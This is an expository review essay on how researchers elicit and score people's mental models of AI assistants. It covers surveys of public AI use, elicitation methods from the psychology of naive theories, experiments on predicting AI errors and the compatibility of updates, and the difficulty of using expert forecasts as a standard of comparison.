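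The scenarios drew out more than direct questions usually do. Earlier research had suggested that many people know of only a few of AI's risks to society, but Li's participants raised many different ones when given a particular situation. Bill, in Kempton's thermostat study, also revealed more when he had a particular situation to discuss. People who took the survey on Prolific are used to answering questions online, so the shares who spotted each failure may not hold for the whole population.

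### How many people use AI at all

Comparisons of users with non-users depend on who counts as a user, and surveys differ on this. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2024 survey asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard of chatbots. Three months after Pew's 2026 survey, Rainie and Anderson (2026), in the Elon University report *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% had used a large language model within the past week.

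| Survey | Date | What counted as use | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | May 2025 | Generative AI for work or personal tasks, at least rarely | 63% |
| Searchlight, as analysed by Mishra | August 2025 | AI chatbots, at least sometimes | About 30% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Ever uses AI chatbots | 49% |
| Rainie and Anderson | May 2026 | A large language model in the past week | 65% |

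The share of people who use a chatbot at all should be larger than the share who use one in a given week, but the last two figures show the opposite. Three months of growth is unlikely to explain the 16-point gap. Some people may count reading the AI summaries in search results as using a language model but not as using a chatbot. The samples may also differ, since people who readily fill in online surveys probably use more online services of every kind. Whatever the reason, "users do no better than non-users" could mean rather different things in two of these surveys.

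The word "AI" is even less specific. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports what people in the same Pew survey of 5,119 adults named as the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, and 3% named search engines. Two thirds of adults also said they interact with AI at least several times a week. Only 49% use chatbots, so at least 17% must have been counting something else, perhaps their phones. A poll that asks whether "AI" is reliable therefore combines answers about quite different technologies into a single percentage.

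In the same survey, 18% of all adults were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, 22% were somewhat confident, and 8% were not very or not at all confident. Among chatbot users, more than a third were highly confident. The survey did not test their ability, so the confident group could include both people who know what a chatbot is good at and people who have not yet noticed one make a mistake.

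### When experts are the standard of comparison

Surveys that compare the public with AI experts often ask about things that no laboratory can measure or that haven't happened yet, whereas experts could tell the radon team how quickly the gas decays and a laboratory could confirm it. It also isn't obvious who the AI experts should be. For one comparison, Pew surveyed 1,013 people who had presented or published at AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. Communications of the ACM reports that Pew included people whose work concerned business, society or ethics as well as engineers. Similar shares of the public (58%) and the experts (56%) worried that the US would not go far enough in regulating AI. Because this question measures attitudes, the answers can't show that either group is mistaken.

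For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 US adults in May 2024. They asked whether AI systems could have experiences, such as seeing something or feeling pain. The median researcher put the chance that some system already had them at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. The averages were much higher, at 12% and 16%, because a minority in each group thought it quite likely.

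Both groups thought that AI would become more likely to have experiences over the century, but their figures depended on the form of the question. Some respondents gave a probability for each of several dates, and the public's median for 2100 was 60%. Others gave a date for each of several probabilities, and the public's median date for a 90% chance was 2075. These answers are inconsistent, because the chance by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2075. The second form did not let people answer "never", as Dreksler and colleagues point out, so respondents who doubted that it would ever happen still had to name a year. The public's median probability for "never" was 25%.

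No reference standard exists for any of these answers, and publishing on machine learning doesn't make someone an authority on consciousness. The survey's questions about which abilities require subjective experience are more useful for studying how people misjudge what AI can do. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book, but there was no ability on the list that most of the researchers thought required it.

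A belief about whether chatbots have feelings is a belief about how they work, and it could lead people to overestimate or underestimate what chatbots can do. Someone who thinks that only a feeling being can comfort people, and that chatbots feel nothing, will expect a chatbot to be useless after a bereavement and may never try one. If they do try one and find it comforting, they have to give up one of those beliefs, and may decide either that comforting words don't require feeling or that the chatbot feels something. Researchers can measure how well an AI performs such tasks, although they can't measure what it feels.

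### What AI can do now and what it will do by 2030

The largest of these comparisons comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's staff with the American public. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults answered mostly the same questions in August 2026, and the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now.

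The two groups disagreed about the future. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half the staff thought it would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own.

Anthropic sells AI, so its employees have a financial interest in AI's success, and many chose their careers because they expected AI to succeed. They also work with the technology all day and can see improvements before the public does. Their optimism could come from those interests and expectations or from what they see at work, and researchers can't tell which from the survey. Researchers will be able to score the forecasts in 2030. Until then, using the employees' answers as the reference standard would mean assuming that the company is right about its own product,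 and AI experts have misjudged the pace of progress before.

The agreement about present abilities is the more surprising result, because people misjudged AI in so many experiments. But it is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. The two groups could both be wrong, and people who give similar answers to general questions can still make large errors about particular tasks, as the ChatGPT mathematics problems showed. The groups also differed on how much time AI saves at work. Among US adults who use AI in their jobs, 26% said that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff.

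Part of that difference could be real. An AI company's employees may do more work that AI speeds up, and they have had more practice and more help from colleagues. A nurse and a programmer can both be right when they report very different time savings from the same assistant. But neither figure comes from timing the work, so some of the gap may reflect enthusiasm.

When the researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median result for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Beliefs about time saved contributed most to the difference. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to reason alike about the labour market but start from different estimates of how much work AI will do. An office worker who expected AI to take over three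 quarters of her job would probably forecast about as much unemployment as an Anthropic engineer who expected the same.

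## Whether different methods find the same beliefs

In interviews, drawings and surveys, many people seem to picture a chatbot as something that looks up its answers, but this may not be the same belief in each case. Most of the employees whom Brachman and colleagues interviewed talked about search, many of the people who drew diagrams for Zhang and colleagues had a "super searcher" in mind, and 45% of the Americans in the Searchlight survey chose a database. The groups were thinking of different products, some of which did search, and a program that gathers pages from the web differs from a database with the exact answer in it. These studies don't show whether someone who draws a super searcher would also choose the database in a survey. That depends partly on whether people have any settled belief about chatbots before a researcher asks.

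### Theories or pieces of knowledge

Psychologists had this argument about moving objects in the 1980s. For *Naive Theories of Motion* (1983), a chapter in Gentner and Stevens's book, Michael McCloskey asked students to predict the path of a ball that shoots out of a curved tube lying flat. The ball goes straight once it leaves the tube, because nothing is pushing it sideways any more. Many students thought it would go on curving for a while. Some explained that the tube had given the ball a force or momentum, and that the ball would curve until this wore off. McCloskey found the same idea behind answers to other problems, and noted that it closely resembled the medieval theory of impetus. He concluded that people build a fairly consistent theory of motion from everyday experience.

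Andrea diSessa, with whom Kempton disagreed about thermostats, held that people have no such theory, only a large stock of small intuitions, such as that more effort gets more result or that motion dies away. Each problem brings to mind the intuitions that seem to fit, so people's answers look consistent as long as the problems are alike. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive Reasoning About Abstract and Familiar Physics Problems*, found that people predicted the path of water leaving a curved hose better than the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, although the physics is the same. Someone who applied a general theory of impetus should have got both wrong. A defender of McCloskey could reply that people don't need a theory for the hose because they remember what the water looks like.

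A claim such as "the public thinks chatbots are databases" means very different things under the two views. If McCloskey's view holds for chatbots, 45% of people had the belief before the survey and would still have it a week later, and an interviewer would find it in the same people. The belief would also affect what they expect in situations the survey didn't cover. Someone who really thinks a chatbot fetches stored answers should expect the same question to get the same answer every time, and should doubt that it can write a birthday poem about her cat, since nobody can have stored one.

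If diSessa is right, the 45% depends partly on the question. People may say that a chatbot looks up the capital of Peru, because that is what they would do, but that it makes up the cat poem. Both answers would be sincere, but they wouldn't come from a general theory of chatbots. Telling these people that a chatbot isn't a database would then correct only the first answer. A teacher might do better to go through the situations in which they go wrong, such as when a chatbot cites a source.

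A survey with a single question on the mechanism can't distinguish these possibilities, but a few questions like the one about the cat could. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes lay explanations in general as remarkably coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, which fits diSessa's account better than McCloskey's. It adds that professional scientists may not be so different. Bill's fairly consistent valve theory is a counterexample, but he had been adjusting thermostats for years. Most people have had much less opportunity to work out a theory of chatbots, so a larger share may be making up an answer on the spot.

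### What questions do to the person answering

Kempton's questions "forced" a feedback theory on Bill, who later forgot it. *Foundations of Mental Model Research* (1994), a paper on how managers make decisions, says it is probably impossible to elicit a mental model directly without distorting it. Asking people to explain something can also make them feel that they know less.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. They first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. For four of the 48, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next, tried to answer a question that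 required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower than at the start.

Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta). So people seem to be better at judging whether they can do something than whether they know how a thing works inside.

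A second rating could be lower even if explaining had no effect. People often rate themselves higher the first time, even when nothing happens in between, and some may take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too generous. Two of the three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) controlled for this with a comparison group that explained nothing, and explaining still lowered people's ratings.

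Trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood things they had not explained. In the first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one, and rated all six again. In a later experiment, people who had tried to explain a zip reported knowing less about how snow forms. More people seem to have dropped out of the groups that had to write an explanation, which could have biased the comparison. But the effect was smaller in the experiment where dropout was more uneven, so dropout is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

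If explaining how a zip works can make people doubt what they know about snow, the order of questions in a study of chatbots matters too. Wang and colleagues had people draw and explain how their data travelled, and then asked which parts worried them. Some of the worry may have come from discovering how little they could explain. That wouldn't account for the difference between Gemini and ChatGPT, since people drew both, but it might have raised the number of people with any concern at all. However, Meyers and colleagues measured how much people thought they knew, and people who feel ignorant about a product aren't necessarily afraid of it.

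Even the wording "how it works" is ambiguous, because it can mean how to operate a thing or how its parts produce the result. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students to rate how well they understood how each of 41 devices works. Half saw an ordinary photograph of each device, such as a stapler, and half saw it open or in pieces. Students who saw the whole devices rated their understanding at 5.37 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.22 for those who saw the parts. The average was higher with the ordinary photograph for every device except a spray bottle, where there was almost no difference.

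A dismantled stapler may simply look complicated, but Zemla and Corral got a similar result in a second experiment without pictures. They first asked some students true-or-false questions about mechanisms and others questions about function. The students asked about mechanisms then rated their understanding lower. Somebody who tells a pollster that they understand how chatbots work may likewise mean that they know how to use one, which could be true. The same person might give a lower rating if the pollster had just asked how developers train a language model.

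### When the same people use several methods

In *Mental Model Assessments*, Evans, Jentsch and Hitt (2001) compared three methods of studying mental models, a comparison that is missing for chatbots. They had 36 people do three tasks with the same 20 terms about driving: rate how closely the terms in each pair were related, draw a concept map (a diagram with lines between related terms), and sort cards with the terms on them into groups. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the six possible task orders.

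If the tasks all captured the same mental model, two terms that a driver rated as closely related should also tend to be linked on the driver's concept map and sorted into the same group of cards. Agreement between the same driver's results on different tasks was very low, even lower than agreement between different people doing the same task. On average, a driver's card groups matched a stranger's card groups better than they matched the driver's own concept map. The order of the tasks also affected the results.

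Some of the disagreement between methods is probably noise, because people's answers can vary even when the method stays the same. In *Pathfinder Networks for Measuring Operator Mental Model Structure*, Politowicz, Sato and colleagues (2022) had 48 students rate every pair of terms about a fictional autopilot twice in a single short session. The two ratings differed for just over half of the pairs.

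But noise can't easily explain the whole result. If rating, mapping and sorting all measured the same thing about equally badly, people should agree with themselves across tasks at least as well as they agree with strangers on one task, because they share with a stranger only what drivers in general know. Evans and colleagues found the reverse, so each task must have added something of its own. Differences in format could explain this. Sorting normally puts each card in one group, whereas a map can link a term to several others. Rating requires people to give a number for all 190 possible pairs, including pairs they may never have thought about.

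Those tasks are also fairly similar, since they all use a fixed list of words. An hour's interview and a multiple-choice question have much less in common, so they are unlikely to agree better. The study tested 36 people on a list of driving terms, so it gives a reason to check whether methods agree, but it can't be used to estimate how much their results would differ for AI assistants. However, *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a guide to evaluating explanations of AI systems, cites Evans and colleagues as part of its evidence that different methods can converge.

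Researchers can get two answers out of a single method as well, depending on how they score it. Politowicz and colleagues gave half of their students a lesson with extra slides on the autopilot, including what could make it fail. They turned each student's ratings into a network of linked terms and compared it with the network that the fuller lesson should have produced. Counting correct links, students with the fuller lesson did better, by 5.21 to 4.42, a difference too large to put down easily to chance. The researchers also calculated a similarity score

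*C = X / (T − X)*

where *X* is the number of links the two networks share and *T* is the number of links in both networks added together. For example, a student with 11 links, five of which appear among nine expected ones, would score 5 / (20 − 5), or 0.33. This score goes down when a student adds wrong links, and simply counting the correct ones ignores them. The averages were 0.37 with the fuller lesson and 0.32 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The two results don't contradict each other, but a paper that reported only one of them would leave a different impression of how much the lesson had helped.

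### Choosing a method by what it predicts

When methods disagree, researchers can check which of them best predicts how well people perform a task. In *Measuring mental models*, Rowe and Cooke (1995) tested four techniques against people's performance at finding faults in a system. People thought aloud, drew diagrams, rated how closely each pair of 11 components was related, and did a "laddering" interview, in which they listed the system's parts and connections from memory. Three of the techniques predicted performance. Two of these, the laddering interview and the ratings, each improved the prediction even when the researchers already had the results of the other.

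The interview and the ratings were both useful, partly because they measured different things. Two methods can therefore disagree without either having failed. Cook, Rowe and colleagues also identified techniques that predicted how well students found faults, in this case in aircraft electronics, in *An Evaluative Comparison of Techniques for Measuring Student System Knowledge*. They wanted teaching software to be able to diagnose what a student had not understood.

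For AI assistants, the equivalent of finding faults would be a prediction task or spotting the wrong answers in a mixed set. Quite possibly, no technique for eliciting people's beliefs about how an assistant works would predict who does well. That result would be useful because it would mean that correcting people's mistakes about how assistants work is a poor way to correct their mistakes about what assistants can do.

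But a technique that predicts performance well may be bad at discovering beliefs. The researcher has to supply the list of components that people rate in pairs. The office worker in Tullio's study who thought that the manager set the colour of the display by hand could not have expressed this belief by rating pairs from a list of microphones, keyboards and calendars. She would have rated the pairs anyway, and the researchers would have obtained a network of sensors that didn't reflect what she believed.

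Kirsten Revell's doctoral thesis, *Mental Models: Understanding Domestic Energy Systems and User Behaviour* (2015), continues Kempton's work on home heating. Revell developed the Quick Association Check, a method designed to reduce bias when capturing people's mental models of their heating controls and how they say they use them. She first applied it to six householders. Differences in their mental models explained differences in how they said they used the controls, and misunderstandings about how the controls work together helped explain why some households used more energy than others.

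The agreement between beliefs and reported behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems, because people may describe their habits to fit the explanation they have just given. The energy use is better evidence, but it comes from only six households. Revell's separate case studies also include people whose beliefs and behaviour didn't match. One had a feedback model of the thermostat but used the thermostat partly as a valve theorist would. Another behaved like a feedback theorist without having the model, as Bill sometimes did.

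### One chatbot or AI in general

This concern dates back to at least 1997, when Sasse devoted a doctoral thesis to the subject, *Eliciting and describing users' models of computer systems*. *Team mental models* (2000), a review of ways to measure team members' shared understanding, found that the best method was unclear. Cena and Grasso (2025), in *Exploring users' mental models of conversational agents*, reviewed 48 studies of chatbots and voice assistants published between 2000 and 2023, and found inconsistent methods and no standard way to evaluate what users believe. They also found that people's mental models depend on how an assistant communicates, whether it has a body, and what role it plays. Two studies can therefore disagree because their chatbots communicated differently, even if the researchers asked identical questions.

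In the 88 studies of AI that Sanchez et al. reviewed, some researchers wanted to evaluate how people understand one particular system, as Tullio and colleagues did, while others wanted to bring out lay theories about a whole class of systems, such as chatbots or AI in general. These two kinds of study can produce different results without either being wrong. Wang's participants had four pictures of Gemini and only one of ChatGPT, so a question about "chatbots" would have made many of them pick one picture and leave out another.

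A study of a single product can also pick up beliefs about AI in general. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes "AI" as a general category from which people draw their ideas of particular systems. People who have used an assistant for ten minutes have little else to base their ideas on. Li and colleagues relied on this, perhaps without meaning to, when they asked people about Waso, a fictional chatbot. Apart from what the scenarios told them, their answers must have come from what they already thought about other systems. If people described a newly released assistant in much the same way as a fictional one, the researchers would have learned what people think of AI in general and hardly anything about the product.

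Analogies and human-like descriptions, which Sanchez et al. found alongside functional and structural models, are especially likely to change between methods. For example, a man might think of his AI assistant as a keen new employee. An interviewer would write down an analogy and could ask how far he means it. If asked to draw the assistant, he might draw a little person at a desk. In the Searchlight survey, the option closest to that picture was a human in the background who writes the answer. If he chose it, the researchers would have recorded a false belief about how the assistant works that he doesn't hold.

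Researchers seldom consider such differences when choosing their methods. They mostly go by the type of system and the habits of their field. According to Sanchez et al., this is particularly true of work on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assist vehicles. Choosing methods this way makes it risky to compare people's beliefs about different technologies. If researchers mostly gave drivers a questionnaire about performance and chatbot users a blank sheet of paper, drivers would appear to have views on how well their cars work and chatbot users on where their data goes, even if both groups had views on both. Sanchez et al. offer nine practical guidelines for choosing methods more deliberately and making studies easier to compare.

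Researchers will try out some of the methods at a workshop that Sanchez and colleagues are organising. The organisers' list includes interviews, thinking aloud, structured judgements such as prediction tests, and things people make, such as drawings or sorted cards. The researchers will work in pairs, with one eliciting the other's mental model of a coding agent or an image generator using whichever method they like. Two pairs may well arrive at different accounts of the same coding agent. They won't know whether the people or the methods caused the difference unless someone repeats the exercise with the same partner and a different method.

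## Where AI assistants differ from the devices the methods were built for

Two studies of the same coding agent may disagree because its developers updated it between the studies, or because it handled the same request differently each time. This rarely happens with calculators and thermostats, the kind of machines on which researchers developed most of their methods. AI assistants also answer in ordinary language, have surprised experts, and are hard to explain even for people who can inspect them. All of these differences have precedents in older technology, so researchers can keep most of their methods, but they need to change how they apply them and how they score the answers.

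### Opening the system

Norman's scheme assumes that a designer or teacher has an accurate and complete conceptual model of the device. *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that nobody has one for products built on language models. These models are harder to understand than Kempton's thermostats, which had a switch under the cover. Many companies keep the details of training secret, and even when a company publishes the billions of numbers that make up a model, its engineers can't fully explain how those numbers produced a particular reply. Researchers therefore have no complete account against which to score people's beliefs.

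For users, though, little has changed, since Kempton's householders also formed their theories of the thermostat without looking inside it. Eslami and colleagues could find out what people had got wrong about Facebook's news feed even though the company kept the details of its algorithm secret.

Experts also agree on enough to judge most of the beliefs found in interviews and surveys. They know that no employee wrote the replies in advance, that the weights stay fixed while people use the product, and whether a given product can search the web. Explanations of a particular result are harder to judge. Suppose an assistant adds up a restaurant bill wrongly and three users explain the error. One thinks an employee typed the total in a hurry, which is false. Another thinks the assistant had no calculator tool, which a researcher can check. The third thinks the model saw too few bills of that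 kind in training, which could be right, but even an engineer at the company might be unable to tell.

Researchers who counted that last explanation as a mechanism error would be claiming to know more than the engineer does. They need a separate category for beliefs on which experts have no agreed answer. They should decide what belongs in it before they read the interviews, or they will use it for whatever is awkward to classify. Some beliefs can leave the category later, once they can be tested. PatchLens, for instance, lets a user change part of a model's internal state and see whether the answer changes.

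*Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) concludes that, because language models are opaque, users have to learn about them more through practical experience than by analysing their mechanism. How much they can learn this way depends on how regular the assistant's mistakes are.

### When the same request brings different answers

Most people learn what a device does by repeating an action and noticing what happens. Hoefer points out that this works less well with a language model, because similar requests can get different replies. An experiment with a much simpler AI shows how irregularity can interfere with learning.

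Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish two questions about a system: how it works, and when it makes mistakes. These closely match mechanism and capability. To study the second question, they had online workers play a game set on an assembly line, where an AI named Marvin recommended whether to treat each passing object as defective. The objects varied in shape, colour and size. Workers could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting earned them 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, while pressing the button earned nothing. The researchers had chosen at random which objects were defective, so workers could not judge the objects themselves. Workers saw the result after every choice, and they could make money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

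In one version, Marvin was wrong about small circles and right about everything else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began overriding Marvin on small red circles. She then lost more money on small blue circles, began overriding Marvin on those too, and made another mistake on a red one. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before she realised colour made no difference. Overall, workers earned less when Marvin's mistakes followed two patterns, such as red squares and small circles, than when they followed one. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more features.

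The researchers then made the mistakes less regular. The last column below, calculated from the payments, gives the average amount a worker would earn by accepting Marvin's recommendation on an object outside the pattern.

| Marvin's errors on objects that fit the pattern | Marvin's errors on other objects | Workers' choices over time | Average gain from accepting on other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
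| 100% | 0% | Improved | 4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | Improved | 4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | Improved, with less trust in Marvin | 4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | Hardly improved, about 50% correct | 1 cent |

Workers could cope when the AI system, Marvin, was occasionally right about an object it usually got wrong, but they made almost no progress once it also made occasional mistakes on objects it usually got right. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people find this pattern hard to learn, and they recommend that developers sometimes prefer a slightly less accurate system whose mistakes are easier to predict.

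The payments may also have contributed to the poor result in the last row. Even a worker who knew the pattern perfectly would have gained only a cent on average by accepting, and would have risked losing 16, so a cautious person could reasonably press the button every time. On the other hand, the researchers discarded the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying. Some of them may have been trying and failing, in which case the remaining results make the task look easier than it was.

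AI assistants are probably closer to the last row than to the others, and their users seldom find out straight away whether an answer was right. Bansal and colleagues also note that two cases can look the same to a person but different to the AI. For example, two spreadsheets may look identical on screen although one stores its dates as text.

Saßmannshausen and Wagener describe two studies of professionals that suggest a language model's mistakes are hard to foresee. In one, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants who used GPT-4 did better than other consultants on tasks within its abilities and worse on tasks outside them. In the other, by Goh and colleagues, physicians who used GPT-4 did no better than those who didn't, although GPT-4 by itself did better than both groups. The consultants seem to have relied on it too much for some tasks, and the physicians too little. Newer models have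 long since surpassed GPT-4. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), there is still little research comparing different patterns of error.

An assistant's replies can vary, however, without changing the result. It could write 20 differently worded letters of complaint, all of them good. People also learn useful things about irregular events, such as which bus tends to be late, without being able to predict every one. So researchers have to measure whether the variation matters for a given task. It mattered for hotel bookings in the study by Wang and colleagues, where both chatbots responded so inconsistently that the researchers had to fix the prompts.

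To measure how an AI assistant's answers vary, researchers need to run each request several times and also try a range of similar requests. Suppose an assistant answers ten questions about buses ten times each and is right 60% of the time. It might get every question right six times out of ten. Or it might always get six questions right and the other four wrong, perhaps because those four are about routes with a separate weekend timetable. In the second case, regular users could learn to avoid weekend questions. In the first, they could learn only that four answers in ten are wrong, and that it might be worth asking again and comparing the answers.

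A study that ran each question once could get 60% in both cases, so its results wouldn't distinguish them. It would also be unfair to participants, because if someone predicts that an assistant will get a question right, and it does so six times out of ten, chance decides whether a single run makes the prediction look right or wrong. Researchers should therefore ask participants how many times out of ten the assistant will succeed, and compare their answers with the results of at least ten runs.

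### When abilities change within months

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed this length doubling every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, and a study can easily take a year from first interview to publication. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that models were still improving rapidly at abilities relevant to AI research.

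The doubling time of METR's time horizon seems secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. But METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the figure doesn't show how fast assistants are getting better at planning meals or finding bus times. An assistant that already wrote good complaint letters a year ago had little room to improve at them.

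An update can also make a user's results worse, even if it makes the assistant more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied whether updates are compatible with what users have already learned. They measure this by taking the cases that the old version got right and asking what share of them the new version also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

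Suppose Ruth has 100 jobs for her assistant, and it can do 80 of them. After a year she knows exactly which 20 it gets wrong and does those herself, so all 100 come out right. The company then releases a version that can do those 20 but fails at ten of the 80 she trusts it with. Its accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but it can do only 70 of the 80 jobs the old version could do, so its compatibility with that version is 87.5%. If Ruth carries on as before, ten jobs will come out wrong, and she will do 20 by hand unnecessarily. Her expectations, which were correct before the update, are now too high for ten jobs and too low for 20.

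In tests on three high-stakes tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. They improved compatibility by penalising new errors during retraining. Their systems sorted cases into categories, so the results don't show how often an update to a modern assistant takes away something its users relied on. Ruth's update is an invented and rather unlucky example. A new version that only adds abilities would leave users expecting too little of it.

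Some expectations come from other products. Hoefer had 18 people describe their day aloud to TellTime, a calendar program that used a language model to turn speech into entries. The program generally handled long accounts that jumped back and forth in time well, but some participants dictated fragments such as "9 am ate breakfast". One said Siri had got her used to hurrying. Another, who had used Zoom's automatic transcripts, assumed he had to "speak like a computer". The computer science students were the most cautious, while people with less experience of technology talked more freely. A few participants became more conversational as they went on.

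The sample was small and included easily recruited students, so the difference between the groups may not hold elsewhere, but it fits what Luger and Sellen found among people who had given up on Siri. Technical experience can make people's expectations less accurate if most of it was with weaker systems. Hoefer adds that a company can give a product entirely different "brains" under the same "skin", so users have no visible reason to try again.

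Older systems changed too. Facebook has altered its news feed many times, and a heating engineer could replace a furnace without explaining the new one. Assistants also don't change constantly, because developers train models in separate episodes, as Saßmannshausen and Wagener point out. Researchers who finish their interviews between two updates are studying a fairly stable system, as long as the company hasn't changed the assistant's instructions or tools.

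Researchers running a longer study need to plan for changes to the assistant. Tullio and colleagues kept their office display stable by turning off its learning. Researchers can sometimes do the same with a fixed version of a model, for as long as the company keeps it available, but their participants will then be learning about a product that the rest of the public no longer uses. If the researchers let the product change, they have to test it again whenever they ask for new predictions.

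Researchers should record the model's version, the date, and settings such as web search and memory for both the tests of the assistant and the interviews. If they also publish the requests they used in the tests, another team can run them on a later version and see which expectations have gone out of date.

Researchers should also record which assistants participants have used and when they last tried the task in question. One person may think an assistant can't find a faulty formula because one failed to in 2023. Another may assume the same without ever having asked one to try. Both would make the same low prediction and get the same error score, but only the first has outdated evidence to set aside.

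### When the experts are surprised too

Engineers agreed about how thermostats work, and the radon team could ask a physicist how fast the gas decays. But the people who know most about AI have repeatedly been wrong about how quickly it would improve, so their opinions are a doubtful standard for judging the public. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Leaders of AI companies were generally slightly too optimistic.

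Some forecasts were far off. Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the other forecasters expected. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the result formally.

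These examples come mostly from tests and company revenue. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth. Todd had a stake in the comparison because he had argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, though he reports that his own forecasts were mostly too low as well.

Written descriptions of AI can also be out of date when they are published. In January 2026, Saßmannshausen and Wagener gave mathematics as an example of AI's surprising weaknesses, citing scores of under 2% on FrontierMath. Those scores came from 2024 models, and according to Todd's figures, AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025. Saßmannshausen and Wagener also warn that AI's abilities keep shifting. Researchers who had used their list of weaknesses as an answer key would have marked correct beliefs about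 AI's mathematical ability as wrong.

Forecasting AI progress badly is a different error from misjudging what a current product can do. A superforecaster could have known exactly what assistants could do in August 2025 and still have greatly underestimated what they would do by September 2026. Likewise, the public's low forecasts don't show that people underestimate the assistants they use. Someone may expect AI to progress slowly and still trust an assistant too much when asking about tomorrow's bus. A study that asks about both current abilities and future progress should score the two separately and wait to score each forecast until the date it refers to.

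Researchers can measure an assistant's present abilities directly, without relying on expert opinion. The prediction tasks used such measurements as their reference standard, which works well wherever researchers can count successes but is harder to apply to work with no answer key. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind, and Newsroom America summarises the results of two. Models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The first result depends on the staff's judgement because there was no other way to decide whether a design was useful. The second gives researchers reason to be cautious about having another model mark the answers to save time.

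Even a careful measurement of AI can depend on which people were tested and which of their attempts were counted. METR bases its task lengths on how long human testers took. ErnestScribbler calculated that if those testers were systematically too fast or too slow, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, the lengths would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the human attempts that failed would raise them by 28 to 47%. A plain success rate, such as "it found the faulty formula in 19 of 20 spreadsheets", doesn't depend on how long an accountant would have taken.

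A study of everyday requests will usually need more than one standard for judging the assistant's answers. Researchers can count how many bus times it gets right, but for letters of complaint they could have several people rate its letters without knowing who wrote them, and report how often the raters agreed. If experienced raters disagree about whether a letter is good, a member of the public who expected it to be good hasn't clearly made a mistake.

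### When the system talks

People judge one another partly by how they speak, and *Design for Calibrated Trust in AI* (Diefenbach, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) argues that this habit misleads them when they use a chatbot. A person who speaks fluently about a subject often knows a good deal about it and usually gives some hint of how certain they are. A language model writes fluently whether or not the content is right, and its wording is not a reliable sign of certainty. The paper also argues that companies present chatbots in a contradictory way. They invite people to talk to the chatbot as if it were a person, but their disclaimers make users responsible for checking it as they would a machine.

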